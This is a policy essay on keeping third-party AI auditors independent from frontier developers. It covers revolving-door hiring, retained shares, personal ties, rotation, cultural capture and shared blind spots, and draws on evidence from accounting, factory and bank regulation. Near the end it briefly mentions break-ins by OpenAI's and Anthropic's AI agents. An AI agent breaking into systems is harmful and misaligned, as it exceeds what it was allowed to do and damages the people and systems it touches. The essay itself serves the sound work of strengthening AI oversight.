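Three of these people went from jobs at OpenAI to evaluation or audit policy, and a fourth had been a consultant at OpenAI. Only one case is in the other direction, and it involved talks rather than a completed move. Staff pages list where current employees used to work but usually omit people who have left, so this doesn't show that few evaluators leave for developers. Counting departures would require old copies of the pages or a list from the evaluator.

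The cases also differ in importance. Brundage's institute does not conduct audits, so his years at OpenAI cannot affect a verdict on a model, though they may affect his ideas about what makes a good audit. Dattani's moves between evaluators matter mainly for whether METR and Transluce can check each other independently. The overlap is most direct for the METR researcher and the Transluce co-author, who helped evaluate a company that had paid them.

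This suggests that the conditions for the patent-office effect are present, though it doesn't show that anyone softened a finding. Patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years and could make up to $160,000 as newly qualified patent attorneys. Kahn reports that developers often lure away the few people with the skills to audit them with lucrative offers. The difference in pay is probably much larger than it was for the examiners.

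Bak-Coleman expects defenders of the evaluators to reply that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the company. Bak-Coleman answers that the structure matters more than anyone's conduct, because the public has to find the evaluators credible. This is a fair point about independence in appearance, but whether someone has sold their shares makes a considerable difference to independence in fact.

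### Shares kept after leaving

A former employee who keeps shares in a developer still gains when it does well. Suppose an evaluator left with shares worth $2 million. If a damaging report reduced the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000. Most reports would have no such effect, but whenever she decided how to word a finding, she would know that harsher wording could lose her money.

Equity in the developer is also a career tie because the developer may keep some control over it. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell without the company's help, and an agreement might let the company delay a sale or buy the shares back. A former employee who holds shares could have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if no single report would change the share price. Shares in a rival could instead give an auditor a reason to judge the developer too harshly.

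In accounting, SEC rules bar auditors who work on a company's audit, and their immediate families, from holding any direct investment in the company. New auditors can comply by selling any such investment before they sign the contract or start work, whichever comes first. An accountant who moves to a client must give up any stake in the old firm but may keep a fixed pension that does not depend on the firm's profits.

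The same distinction would work for AI auditors. A fixed payment that the developer cannot cancel is a minor concern, while shares, options and discretionary bonuses are serious ones. Brundage and co-authors propose banning lead auditors from holding direct equity, and the ban should also cover anyone who decides on elicitation, grading or the final wording. This would exclude some early employees, who may know the developer best, because they will be unable or unwilling to sell their shares.

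### Questions and waiting periods

Whoever appoints the audit team should put these questions to each member in writing, before the work starts:

- Which AI developers have you worked or consulted for in the past four years, and when did each job end?
- Did you help to make any model, safeguard, test or policy that this audit covers, however long ago?
- Do you own or expect to receive shares, options or other payments from any developer, and can the developer cancel or delay them?
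- Have you signed anything that limits what you may say about a developer?
- In the past year, have you applied to a developer, discussed a job with one or turned down an offer?
- Will you tell us the same day if any of these answers changes?

The question about job applications should include unsuccessful ones, because an auditor whom the developer rejected last month might resent the developer or might be planning to apply again.

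The evaluating organisation should also say which of its staff have left for a developer in the past three years and what they worked on. If several members of the last audit team now work for the company they audited, current staff may well see an audit as a route to a job there.

The answers then need consequences. The periods below are judgements, since the research does not show exactly how long any of them should be.

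| Tie | Suggested rule | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to make what the audit covers | No part in judging it, with no time limit | Small, if someone else can understand the work |
| Left the developer less than a year ago | No decisions on scope, elicitation, grading or wording | Loses the judgement of people with the freshest inside knowledge |
| Left one to four years ago | Disclosure in the report | Very small |
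| Pending application, job talks or offer | Immediate withdrawal, and a check of work already done | May remove a specialist in the middle of a test |
| Job at the audited developer after the report | One-year wait | May discourage people from becoming evaluators |
| Shares or options in any developer | Sale before the audit, or no decisions in it | Excludes some early employees |

A look-back period longer than one year would be hard to justify. The SEC study found no difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest, and knowledge of a developer's systems goes out of date quickly, so a three-year wait would waste much of what a former employee knows. During the one-year wait, the team can still interview that person about how the company works, which preserves most of the expertise while leaving the decisions to others.

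Pending applications deserve the strictest treatment, because the studies of credit analysts found favouritism shortly before a move. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, already has a suitable procedure in its rule *Employment or association with attest clients*. Audit team members must report any plan to discuss a job with the client and any offer they receive. They must then leave the audit until they have rejected the offer or stopped looking. Colleagues who hear about the plan should report it too, and the firm considers whether to redo the person's earlier work. Under this rule, the METR evaluator who was reportedly in talks with Anthropic would have had to step aside.

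Reassigning staff who are discussing jobs with the developer is harder for an evaluator with five employees than for an accounting firm with thousands. A small evaluator can prepare by training two people for each important test, which also makes it easier to check the work of someone who leaves. It should also make sure that staff lose little by reporting a conversation with a recruiter. If reporting takes them off interesting work for months, they will stop doing it.

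The look-ahead period should apply only to the developer that the person audited. Kempf argues for a targeted rule like this because an industry-wide ban would remove more of the incentive to do good work. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite their findings, also warn that cooling-off periods can deter talented people from joining. A targeted rule reduces the temptation to please one company, but it doesn't remove the temptation to seem agreeable to all of them. Patent examiners, for example, favoured neighbouring firms as well as their future employers.

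A clause in the audit contract could enforce the limit on hiring. If the developer hired a member of the audit team within a year of the report, it would have to pay another evaluator to repeat that person's part of the work and publish the result. The original evaluator would stay on, so the developer could not use a job offer to remove an evaluator. The original evaluator would also need to change any tests that its former employee knew in detail, as the PCAOB asks audit firms to consider doing. Lawyers should check the clause, because agreements that restrict hiring can break competition or employment law.

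For cases that fit none of these rules, METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a useful test. It is to write down the full details of the conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. Someone outside the evaluating organization should answer, because colleagues who like and respect the person will have trouble imagining how a stranger would react.

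## Checking personal relationships and repeated contact

An auditor who has never worked for a developer, and doesn't want to, may still live with someone who does. This tie can make the auditor reluctant to criticise the other person's work or too quick to believe their explanations. It is also harder to check than a former job, because most people reasonably consider their relationships private.

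### Which ties accounting rules cover

The table lists social ties roughly from strongest to weakest and compares the international ethics code for accountants, IESBA (2025), with the US SEC's accounting rules. The order is only a guide, since a cousin an auditor has met twice matters less than a friend she phones every day.

| Tie to someone at the client | International code | SEC rules |
|---|---|---|
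| Spouse or partner | Auditor must leave the team if the spouse is a director or officer or has significant influence over the accounts | Auditor is not independent if the spouse has an accounting or financial oversight role, or any direct investment in the client |
| Parent, sibling or adult child | Firm must deal with the threat, for example by changing the auditor's duties | Same ban on accounting and oversight roles |
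| Housemate | Auditor must consult the firm if the relationship is close and the other person is senior enough | General test |
| Close friend | As for a housemate | General test |
| Former classmate | General test, unless they are also close | General test |
| Co-author | As for a classmate | General test |
| Member of the same community | As for a classmate | General test |

Under the SEC's general test, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the accountant's ability to judge impartially. The international code has a similar test. Both could cover any friendship, but neither specifies which friendships an auditor should report.

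The specific rules also depend on the other person's job. They focus on people who can influence the accounts, so an auditor's brother could work in the client's warehouse without causing a problem. In an AI audit, the equivalents are the people who build, test or approve the safeguards under review.

The SEC brought its first cases over close personal relationships between auditors and clients in 2016. According to the SEC's *Ernst & Young, Former Partners Charged With Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2016), Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million over the conduct of two audit partners. One had become close friends with a client's finance chief. The two stayed overnight at each other's homes, travelled together with their families and exchanged hundreds of messages. The firm had told the partner to improve its relationship with this client, a "troubled account". The other partner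 was in a romantic relationship with the chief accounting officer of a company she helped to audit.

Other partners noticed warning signs in both cases but did not look into them properly. The SEC's announcement doesn't mention any errors in either company's accounts, so the penalties were for the relationships and the firm's assurances that it was independent. Ernst & Young had asked its staff about family, jobs and money, but not specifically about other close relationships. AEF-1 leaves a similar gap because it names only the direct equity of spouses and dependants.

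*Implications for Issuers from Recent Auditor Independence Enforcement Cases*, a note to companies from the law firm Davis Polk, says that audit firms may respond to the enforcement cases by asking a client's managers what they know about personal relationships with auditors. AI auditors could do the same, and a developer could ask the staff whose work is under review whether they are close to anyone on the audit team. This would make it harder for one person to hide a relationship.

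### School ties between auditors and clients in China

The most detailed evidence on weaker ties comes from China, where individual auditors sign audit reports and a public register lists their education. Researchers can therefore check whether an auditor went to the same university as someone at the client without asking either of them.

Guan and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, found that companies whose executives had attended the same school as their auditors reported more profit that depended on discretionary accounting adjustments, and were more likely to have to revise their profits downward later. Investors also reacted less to these companies' reported profits. *Guanxi and Auditing*, CUHK Business School's summary of this research, adds that the connected auditors were more likely to give favourable opinions,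 even to companies in financial distress, and that any objections they raised tended to be milder.

He, Rui and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Ties between External Auditors and Audit Committee Members Affect Audit Quality?*, looked instead at ties to the client's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. An earlier working paper by He, Pittman and colleagues gives results for school ties alone. It covered 6,998 yearly audits of listed companies from 2004 to 2010, about 18% of which had a school tie. The researchers first measured how often auditors issued a modified opinion, a report with a reservation or an explanatory warning. A school tie cut the odds of one by about a third, which would lower the average rate from 7.6% to about 5.2%.

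When there was a school tie, He and colleagues found that the odds that a company later had to correct its accounts were 36% higher, and the odds that regulators punished it for misreporting were about 70% higher. This suggests that the auditors gave fewer warnings because they had missed or excused real problems, not because they had persuaded companies to correct their mistakes before the reports came out.

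Connected auditors also earned about 3% more, or roughly 16,000 yuan per audit. The researchers doubt that auditors would risk their licences for so little, and think it more likely that small favours created a sense of obligation. If they are right, a rule against bribes would not help much.

Two people can attend the same university without meeting, so a shared school is only a rough sign of a relationship. The study's effects often looked larger when the committee member chaired the committee or came from the same department as the auditor, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore gives only weak support for ranking ties by strength.

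Companies may also choose auditors they expect to be lenient. *The Downside of the Network Ties between CEO/CFOs and Auditors through External Directorships* found that companies changing auditors between 2003 and 2012 were more likely to appoint one that their chief executive or finance chief already knew from serving on another company's board. In reply, He and colleagues say that companies choose the audit firm, whereas their own study is about individual auditors within it. The distinction matters less to someone appointing an AI auditor than to a researcher, because a tie is a warning sign whether it softened the auditor's judgement or the developer picked a lenient auditor.

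Such effects may be unusually easy to find in China, because personal networks play a large part in business there. CUHK Business School reports that the effect of school ties was weaker for large audit firms and for auditors based far from the client. Many AI evaluators are small and close to the companies they evaluate. METR, for example, is much smaller than a large accounting firm and is just across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco.

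### How a friendship can help an audit

Social ties may also help an audit, because people tell friends things that they would not put in an email to an auditor. Sieh and Huang, in *The Social Ties Factor on Audit Quality*, interviewed Wu Donghui, a co-author of the study of audit committees, who explained that a connected committee member may share sensitive information about the company. The member may also support the auditor in a dispute with managers and protect the auditor from dismissal. Wu and colleagues cite a Korean study by Kwon and Yi that linked social ties between auditors and chief executives to higher-quality accounts. The published version of Wu and colleagues' study concludes that the harms of these ties "may outweigh the benefits", while the working paper said that they did.

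In an AI audit, the auditor's friend on the safety team might mention that a monitor stopped working for a week in August. An auditor without that friend might never think to ask for the August records. But the friend might also say over dinner that the team has already fixed the problem, and an auditor who trusts him may not check.

An audit team can keep much of the benefit by treating whatever a friend says as a lead. The auditor who hears about the broken monitor should write it down and pass it to a colleague, who then asks the developer for the records through the normal channel and decides what they show. This would not work for something told in confidence, and an auditor who often hears confidences is probably too close to the developer to judge it.

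### What factory audits show about repeat visits

Auditors can also become friendly with a developer's staff through their work. The largest relevant study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Clothing, toy and electronics brands pay for such audits to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or break other rules.

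The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory so that differences between factories would not distort the results. They also adjusted for the number of previous audits, since factories fix some problems after each visit.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
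| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more per audit |
| The most experienced member had been at the company longer | More, but with smaller gains each year |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| The team was all women instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed instead of all men | 7% more |
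| The visit was unannounced | No significant difference |

Auditors found more violations as they gained experience, but teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded fewer than teams new to it. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they found problems last time and come to see things as the managers do.

The study could not test these explanations directly. A longer list of violations also isn't always more accurate, since a returning auditor might know that what looks like a blocked fire exit is really a cupboard door. The auditing company assigned people mostly by language and availability, so it was less likely to be sending familiar auditors to better factories.

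A returning auditor had about half the effect of payment by the factory or its agent, which is another reason to deal with payment first, but changing the team is much easier. Short and colleagues found that brands could influence who audited their suppliers, yet very few tried. Some managers at auditing companies liked to send the same people back because it made the audit quicker and cheaper. Anyone appointing an AI auditor should therefore ask for the names of the team before signing. A later summary from Harvard Business School recommends unannounced audits by people new to the factory, with at least one woman on the team.

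### Rotating people and rotating firms

Changing the team means losing what its members have learned about the developer. An evaluator may spend weeks of a first audit finding out which records the developer keeps and how its safeguards fit together, but in the next audit can go straight to whatever has changed. The IESBA code accepts that understanding a client is fundamental to a good audit, but warns that long contact can make an auditor too familiar with the client's managers and too worried about losing the account.

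Its solution for listed companies and other organisations of public interest is to rotate the senior auditors. A lead audit partner may serve for seven years in total and must then stay away for five. The partner who reviews the quality of the audit must stay away for three years, and other key partners for two. While away, they can't advise the client or the new team on matters affecting the audit, except to discuss their final year's work with the team. Years spent on the same client at a previous firm count towards the limit.

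Another option is to replace the whole firm, which deals with problems that survive a change of staff, such as the firm's wish to keep the client and its reluctance to admit that an earlier report was wrong. Short and colleagues mention a California rule that requires companies to change, every six years, the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions.

The evidence for rotating individual auditors is better than the evidence for rotating firms, though still indirect. All the factory audits came from one company, so the 4% difference reflects a change of people within the same firm. In Gujarat, false reports were common despite the three-year limit on audit firms. The Gujarat experiment did not test firm rotation separately, but it suggests that rotation achieves little if the client picks the replacement.

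Firm rotation would also be difficult in a field with so few evaluators. The IESBA code has an exception for a smaller version of this problem, when a firm has too few experts to rotate its partners. A regulator can then let a partner stay longer if it sets other conditions, such as regular outside review.

Seven years is far too long for AI, because an evaluator could test a dozen models from one developer in that time and might be in weekly contact with the same engineers. A better limit for the lead would be two years or four major audits, whichever comes first, followed by at least two years away from that developer. Other members could leave in stages. In a team of four, replacing two people each year would always keep two who know the developer alongside two who are new to it. The organisation itself could stay for a fixed three-year term. These numbers are judgements, as no study has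 tested them on AI evaluators.

The new members should choose some of their own tests before they read the previous team's report. If they start from that team's list of tests, they will tend to miss the same problems.

### A disclosure form that protects private lives

Someone checking an audit team can find its members' schools, former employers and joint papers in public records. The form should therefore cover only ties that those records don't show, and only ties to people at the developer whose work or pay the audit could affect.

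Asking "Do you have any close friends at the company?" invites people to decide that a friend isn't very close. Questions about facts are harder to talk oneself out of:

- Is your partner, a relative or anyone you live with employed by the developer or paid by it?
- In the past two years, have you lived with, been on holiday with or stayed overnight with anyone whose work this audit covers?
- In that time, have you lent money to such a person, borrowed from them or exchanged gifts worth more than $100?
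- Are you writing a paper or running a project with any of them now?
- Is there anyone else at the developer to whom you would find it painful to give bad news?

The last question relies on the auditor's own judgement, but it can catch an old friend who lives abroad or a recent falling-out.

The answers should go to a conflicts officer who has no part in the audit and does not report to the developer. In an organisation of five people, everyone works together, so an outside lawyer would be a better choice. The officer needs to know who the other person is and what they do, but not whether two people who live together are a couple. If one question covers partners, relatives and housemates, nobody has to reveal a romance or their sexuality.

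The auditor can disclose much less in the published report. It might say, "One evaluator has a close personal tie to someone who worked on the monitoring controls. That evaluator took no part in testing them." This tells readers what kind of tie existed, which part of the audit it could have affected and what the auditor did about it. If only three people built the controls, even this might identify that person, who never agreed to appear in a report. In that case, the report could refer more broadly to "the developer's safety staff".

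Some readers will think this discloses too little, since they have to trust the officer's judgement about ties they can't see. A regulator or the developer's independent board committee could check that judgement by inspecting the confidential records. Publishing everything would probably make the disclosures less complete, because people who expect their private lives to be published have a strong reason to leave things out.

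Auditors should also be able to withdraw from part of an audit without giving a reason. This places little burden on the team and protects people whose ties are too private to describe even to the officer. The officer should delete the personal details once they are no longer needed, perhaps four years after the report.

### A spouse, a former housemate and a conference circle

The following cases are invented, but all of them could easily arise in a field this small.

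Suppose an evaluator's husband sells the developer's models to businesses. He does no safety work, and the accounting profession's restrictions on relatives' jobs would probably not cover him. But he holds stock options worth $200,000 and earns a commission on sales of each new model. If the evaluator's report delays a release by three months, their household loses income.

The SEC's ban on family investments would keep her off the audit, and that is the right result here too. His commission would be reason enough even without the options. She should also make no decisions in audits of rival developers while he holds the options. If he instead worked in the company canteen on a fixed salary and held no shares, she could reasonably audit the developer after disclosing the relationship.

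An evaluator shared a flat for two years with an engineer who now maintains the developer's monitoring system as part of its safety team. They stopped living together 18 months ago but still have dinner every month. Neither has any financial interest in the other's work.

Excluding him from the whole audit would be excessive. The IESBA code suggests considering how close the relationship is, what job the friend has and what the auditor does on the team, and then keeping the auditor away from the friend's area. The auditor could test whether the model helps with biological weapons while a colleague tests the monitoring. He should not lead the audit, since the report will also cover his friend's work. If the friend ran the whole safety team, the auditor would have no area left to test and would have to withdraw. If they had not spoken since he moved out, a confidential note to the officer would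 be enough.

All four members of an audit team go to the same two or three AI safety conferences each year as the developer's staff. They know perhaps 20 of those staff by name. Four years ago, one of the auditors wrote a paper with a member of the developer's safety team and eight other people.

Recusal makes no sense here because almost every qualified replacement would belong to the same circle. The old co-authored paper is a weak tie, but if the two were writing a paper together now, that would be a reason to keep the evaluator away from the co-author's work. The other ties shouldn't be dismissed, because the Chinese studies found effects from ties no closer than a shared university. The report should state in a sentence that the team and the developer's staff belong to the same professional circle, and the team should add someone from outside it, such as a security tester from banking.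 That person needs the authority to decide some of the grading or wording, or the others may outvote them.

The officer should also ask who pays for the evaluators to attend conferences. If the developer covers their flights and hotels, the evaluators have a financial tie to the developer as well as a social one. Their own organisation can easily end the financial tie by paying instead.

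## Comparing cultures and views of risk

Evaluators can share a developer's view of which risks are serious even if they pay their own way to conferences and have no friends, former jobs or shares at the company. A hazard that neither group takes seriously may then go untested, even if everyone is honest.

### How overseers come to think like an industry

Much of the research on this problem concerns banks. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked why American regulators gave banks so much of what they wanted in the years before the 2008 crisis. In one case, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in court, the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. That put the fees under the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had its credit card subsidiary,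 and the Supreme Court ruled for the bank. In 2003 the OCC received more than 2,700 comments on proposals to free national banks from more state laws. The great majority of those that weren't form letters were opposed, but the agency kept the core of its plan.

The usual explanation for such decisions is self-interest, since an agency may depend on the industry for its budget or its staff may want jobs there. Kwak thought this was incomplete because regulators also act on what they believe is right, and their beliefs also need explaining. His explanation was cultural capture, in which overseers come to see matters as those they oversee do, without being bribed or threatened. Unlike an unconsciously partial auditor, who wants the client to pass, a culturally captured auditor may not care about the result but has adopted the client's idea of what a pass requires.

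Kwak described three channels of influence, which ProMarket quotes: identity, status and relationships.

Identity matters because regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as members of their own group. An AI evaluator and the head of a developer's safety team might both see themselves as trying to prevent a catastrophe. If the safety head says that a monitor's failure was a fluke, the evaluator believes him without asking for the logs, even though she would have asked a sales director for them.

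People also defer to those with higher social, economic or intellectual status. Suppose a young evaluator suspects that a developer's test measures the wrong thing, but the researcher who designed the test also wrote the best-known paper on the method. The evaluator decides he must have misunderstood and leaves his concern out of the report.

Relationships have a similar effect, because people care what their acquaintances think of them. An evaluator might call a serious weakness "an area for improvement" because she will meet the engineers responsible at a workshop next month, where the users it could harm will not be present. Kwak saw the same imbalance in finance, where regulators had more contact with banks than with consumers.

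Kwak expects capture to be most pervasive when overseers resemble the people they oversee and have many social connections with them, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that overseers can identify with, and when the issues are technically complex (cited in Veltrop and de Haan, 2014, *I just cannot get you out of my head*). Frontier AI seems to meet all these conditions. A company that says it builds AI in order to make AI safe gives a safety-minded auditor much more to identify with than a credit card lender would.

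Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. A bad outcome doesn't prove capture, since sensible decisions can turn out badly. Many of the banks' arguments were also plausible at the time. For example, freeing banks from fifty states' rules on fees might have made credit cheaper. Similarly, an AI auditor who agrees with a developer about a risk may have absorbed the developer's outlook, or may have concluded from the evidence that the developer was right.

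Veltrop and de Haan tried to measure the mechanism by surveying supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities. Those who had worked in the financial sector were more likely to identify with it, and the more strongly supervisors identified with it, the worse they performed their supervisory tasks. Identifying strongly as a supervisor partly offset this. These correlations come from a survey in one country and do not establish that identifying with the industry caused the poorer work, but they fit Kwak's account.

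Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, so researchers have not yet agreed on one account of it. They define it as the social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the regulated and marginalise other viewpoints. Anyone checking an auditor can look for signs of this marginalisation in the audit plan, which will usually show whether the team consulted anybody besides the developer about what could go wrong.

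"Capture" may be a misleading word for some of what happens in AI. The definition that Kwak started from requires "intent and action" by the industry, but an evaluator and a developer's safety researcher may have read the same books and belonged to the same community before either had their present job. In that case, the developer didn't change the evaluator's mind. Rotation would also help less, because it can limit what an auditor absorbs from a client over several years but does nothing about an outlook the auditor already had, and the replacement may have the same one.

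### The evidence that AI evaluators share developers' assumptions

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026. In it, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva argue that evaluators and developers have close social ties and share schools of thought. They warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. One of their examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

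The New York example supports the warning about scope better than the argument about social ties. It shows that an audit can miss what matters even if the auditor does exactly what the law requires. But legislators chose the audit's scope, possibly for reasons unrelated to social ties.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports more direct evidence of entanglement. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. By that account, the investigator did not have a spouse on the board while judging the company, but the broader concern remains that the same few people keep meeting in different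 roles. An Anthropic employee also left recently to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models.

Evidence that evaluators share a school of thought has to come from what they choose to measure. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't check how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. "They all lean into that performance-only view of the world," Syphard said. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it gains if customers think existing evaluations are incomplete. The complaint is still plausible, since parts of AI evaluation grew out of efforts to market new models, and marketers want to know the best a model can do.

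Kalkar and colleagues make the related criticism that current laws and proposals for independent verification organisations concentrate on frontier companies and treat safety mainly as the prevention of catastrophe. They cite a 2023 review which found that most evaluations tested what text models could do, and paid less attention to how people interact with AI or how it affects society. An evaluator and a developer might agree about a model's test scores while both know little about what happens when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

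Some of these critics belong to the field they criticise. Bogen used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, her organisation is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and she signed the Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she thinks outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. Her example suggests that people who have worked at an AI company do not necessarily share an outlook, and that the Forum's members do not all think alike.

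### What a shared blind spot costs

An auditor is most useful for finding the hazards that the developer missed. Suppose the developer misses a share p of all serious hazards and the auditor misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss a share pq. If they tend to miss the same hazards, the share is larger:

both miss = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here r is the correlation between the two sides' misses, which is 0 if one side's misses reveal nothing about the other's and rises as the two sides miss more of the same things. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two sides' misses, so the second part of the formula is their covariance, the overlap beyond what chance would produce.

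The table assumes that the developer misses 20% of hazards.

| Auditor | Auditor's miss rate (q) | Correlation (r) | Share that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a different outlook | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Expert who shares the developer's outlook | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Less skilled auditor with a different outlook | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| Less skilled auditor with a slightly similar outlook | 50% | 0.1 | 12% |

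The expert who shares the developer's outlook leaves three times as many hazards undiscovered as an equally skilled expert with a different outlook. An auditor who misses half of all hazards does slightly better than the expert who shares the developer's outlook, provided the auditor's misses are unrelated to the developer's. With these miss rates, the less skilled auditor is the better choice once the correlation between the expert's misses and the developer's exceeds 0.375.

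A correlation of only 0.1 would cancel that advantage, and an outsider who has read the developer's safety policy and the usual research papers could easily reach that level. Hiring an unskilled auditor for the sake of variety would therefore be a mistake. Hiring both an outsider and a like-minded expert is much better, if the budget allows it. If the outsider catches half of the hazards that the developer and the expert both missed, the share that nobody finds falls from 12% to 6%.

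These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured r for AI audits, and it probably varies by type of hazard. The formula also counts every hazard equally, but a missed route to a biological weapon could matter more than a hundred smaller faults. An outsider might add many minor findings but none about the most serious hazard.

Shared blind spots also make an audit look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably small. People can apply the same reasoning to two lists of hazards and conclude from a large overlap that few hazards are missing from both, even when the lists overlap because the people who wrote them share blind spots.

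Suppose there are 100 hazards, and the developer and the auditor each find 80. If their misses are unrelated, they will have about 64 in common. The ecologists' method multiplies 80 by 80 and divides by 64, which gives the correct total of 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will have 72 in common, and the method gives about 89. Together they have found 88, so they would conclude that about one hazard was left when there were actually 12. A developer that cites close agreement with its auditor as a sign of thorough testing may be making this error.

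### The dispute over effective altruism

Arguments about evaluators' outlook often turn into arguments about the effective altruism movement. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for close ties to the movement, and that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too closely tied to the leading companies. These criticisms could mean that evaluators are too gentle with developers or too alarmed about AI. Critics have made both accusations, which require different evidence.

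Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators may be too gentle because some of their donors also invest in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, where an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" assesses BP and Shell and depends on a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Most people would doubt that evaluator's independence even if it had never taken money from an oil company.

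METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers. This is an important protection, but it does not address criticism about donors who own shares in those developers. Bak-Coleman expects the further reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Those donors no longer get richer when the developer succeeds, but the charity does. Suppose a charity holds $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year. If a scandal halves the share price, the charity's yearly giving falls from $50 million to $25 million, and an evaluator that relies on its grants could lose funding.

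The comparison with oil is weak because many of these donors started funding AI safety work out of fear of what AI might do, so an evaluator that wanted to please them could have reason to report more danger. It's hard to predict which way such a donor would push, if at all. If major donors have to disclose their holdings, they should include any they have given to charity.

Other critics say that evaluators exaggerate catastrophic risk. Bak-Coleman describes claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank" claims. Kalkar and colleagues are more measured, but they warn that independent evaluation is exposed to "industry and ideological capture", and they want evaluators to shift their focus from existential risks to everyday ones. Some of them work for Humane Intelligence, which might gain work if audits covered a wider range of risks, but that does not make their argument about neglected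 harms wrong.

Evaluators can reply that some dangers that once sounded far-fetched have already appeared, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents. These incidents were far less serious than human extinction, but they make it hard to dismiss tests of hacking ability as a movement's preoccupation. The stronger form of the criticism is that evaluators could be right about every catastrophic risk and still give too little attention to everything else.

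The two accusations are less contradictory than they look. An evaluation might report that a model has formidable abilities, which makes the product sound impressive, and that the developer's safeguards keep them under control, which makes the company sound responsible. An evaluator could therefore overstate both the model's abilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards in the same report, and the developer would have little reason to complain about either.

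Some people who work on AI safety object to evaluations for another reason. They believe companies should have to prove that a model is safe before building it. In their view, testing a model for dangerous abilities reverses this burden, because the company may continue unless an outsider finds a problem. Testing can reveal a danger but cannot prove that none exists, and few laws would stop a release even after a bad result. The company can still mention its outside testers when asked about safety. These critics also think evaluators say too little about human extinction, and that the public may take their silence as reassurance.

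Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers find it easier to require a test that somebody already knows how to do. The Illinois audit law, for example, would be hard to carry out if nobody had practised. Defenders also argue that few people outside the field have the necessary skills, and that critics should identify a decision that an evaluator got wrong instead of listing who knows whom. Requiring critics to identify a wrong decision is fair when they accuse someone of misconduct, but it is too high a standard for choosing an auditor. People who have worked and lived together are more likely to share opinions, even though many disagree, and whoever appoints the auditor can take that into account without accusing anybody.

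The objection about the burden of proof has little to do with independence. A company could use a test result to avoid regulation even if the evaluator had no ties to anyone and tested the model perfectly. Someone appointing an auditor can leave that debate to legislators. The worry about silence is more relevant, because an evaluator that avoids unwelcome subjects to keep a good relationship has let the relationship shape its work.

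The AI Evaluator Forum has answered some of these concerns in its open letter. The forum says embedded evaluators should complement broader outside scrutiny, not replace it, and asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation when they reach unflattering conclusions. The signatories have very different views of AI, and include Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is known for warning about superintelligence, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for exposing bias in facial recognition. Their signatures show that people with different outlooks can agree on what makes an evaluation credible. But the evaluators who do the work may have a narrower range of outlooks, since most signatories will never test a frontier model for a developer.

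Nobody should disqualify an auditor for belonging to effective altruism, any more than for belonging to a church or a political party. Membership is also a poor guide to whether the auditor and the developer think alike. A team full of effective altruists may share an outlook with one company's safety staff and disagree with another company's managers. It makes more sense to compare each team's views with those of the developer it would audit.

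### Signs that an auditor thinks differently

A statement that an auditor "brings a diverse range of perspectives" is nearly worthless as evidence, because any auditor can write it. A claimed difference in outlook is easier to trust when it has affected something an outsider can check.

One way to look for shared blind spots is to collect separate predictions before testing. The audit team and the developer's safety team each write down which tests they expect the model to pass, without seeing the other's answers, and a third person keeps both sets until the results arrive. Two competent teams will often agree, so agreement alone is not a bad sign. Mistakes that both teams make are more revealing.

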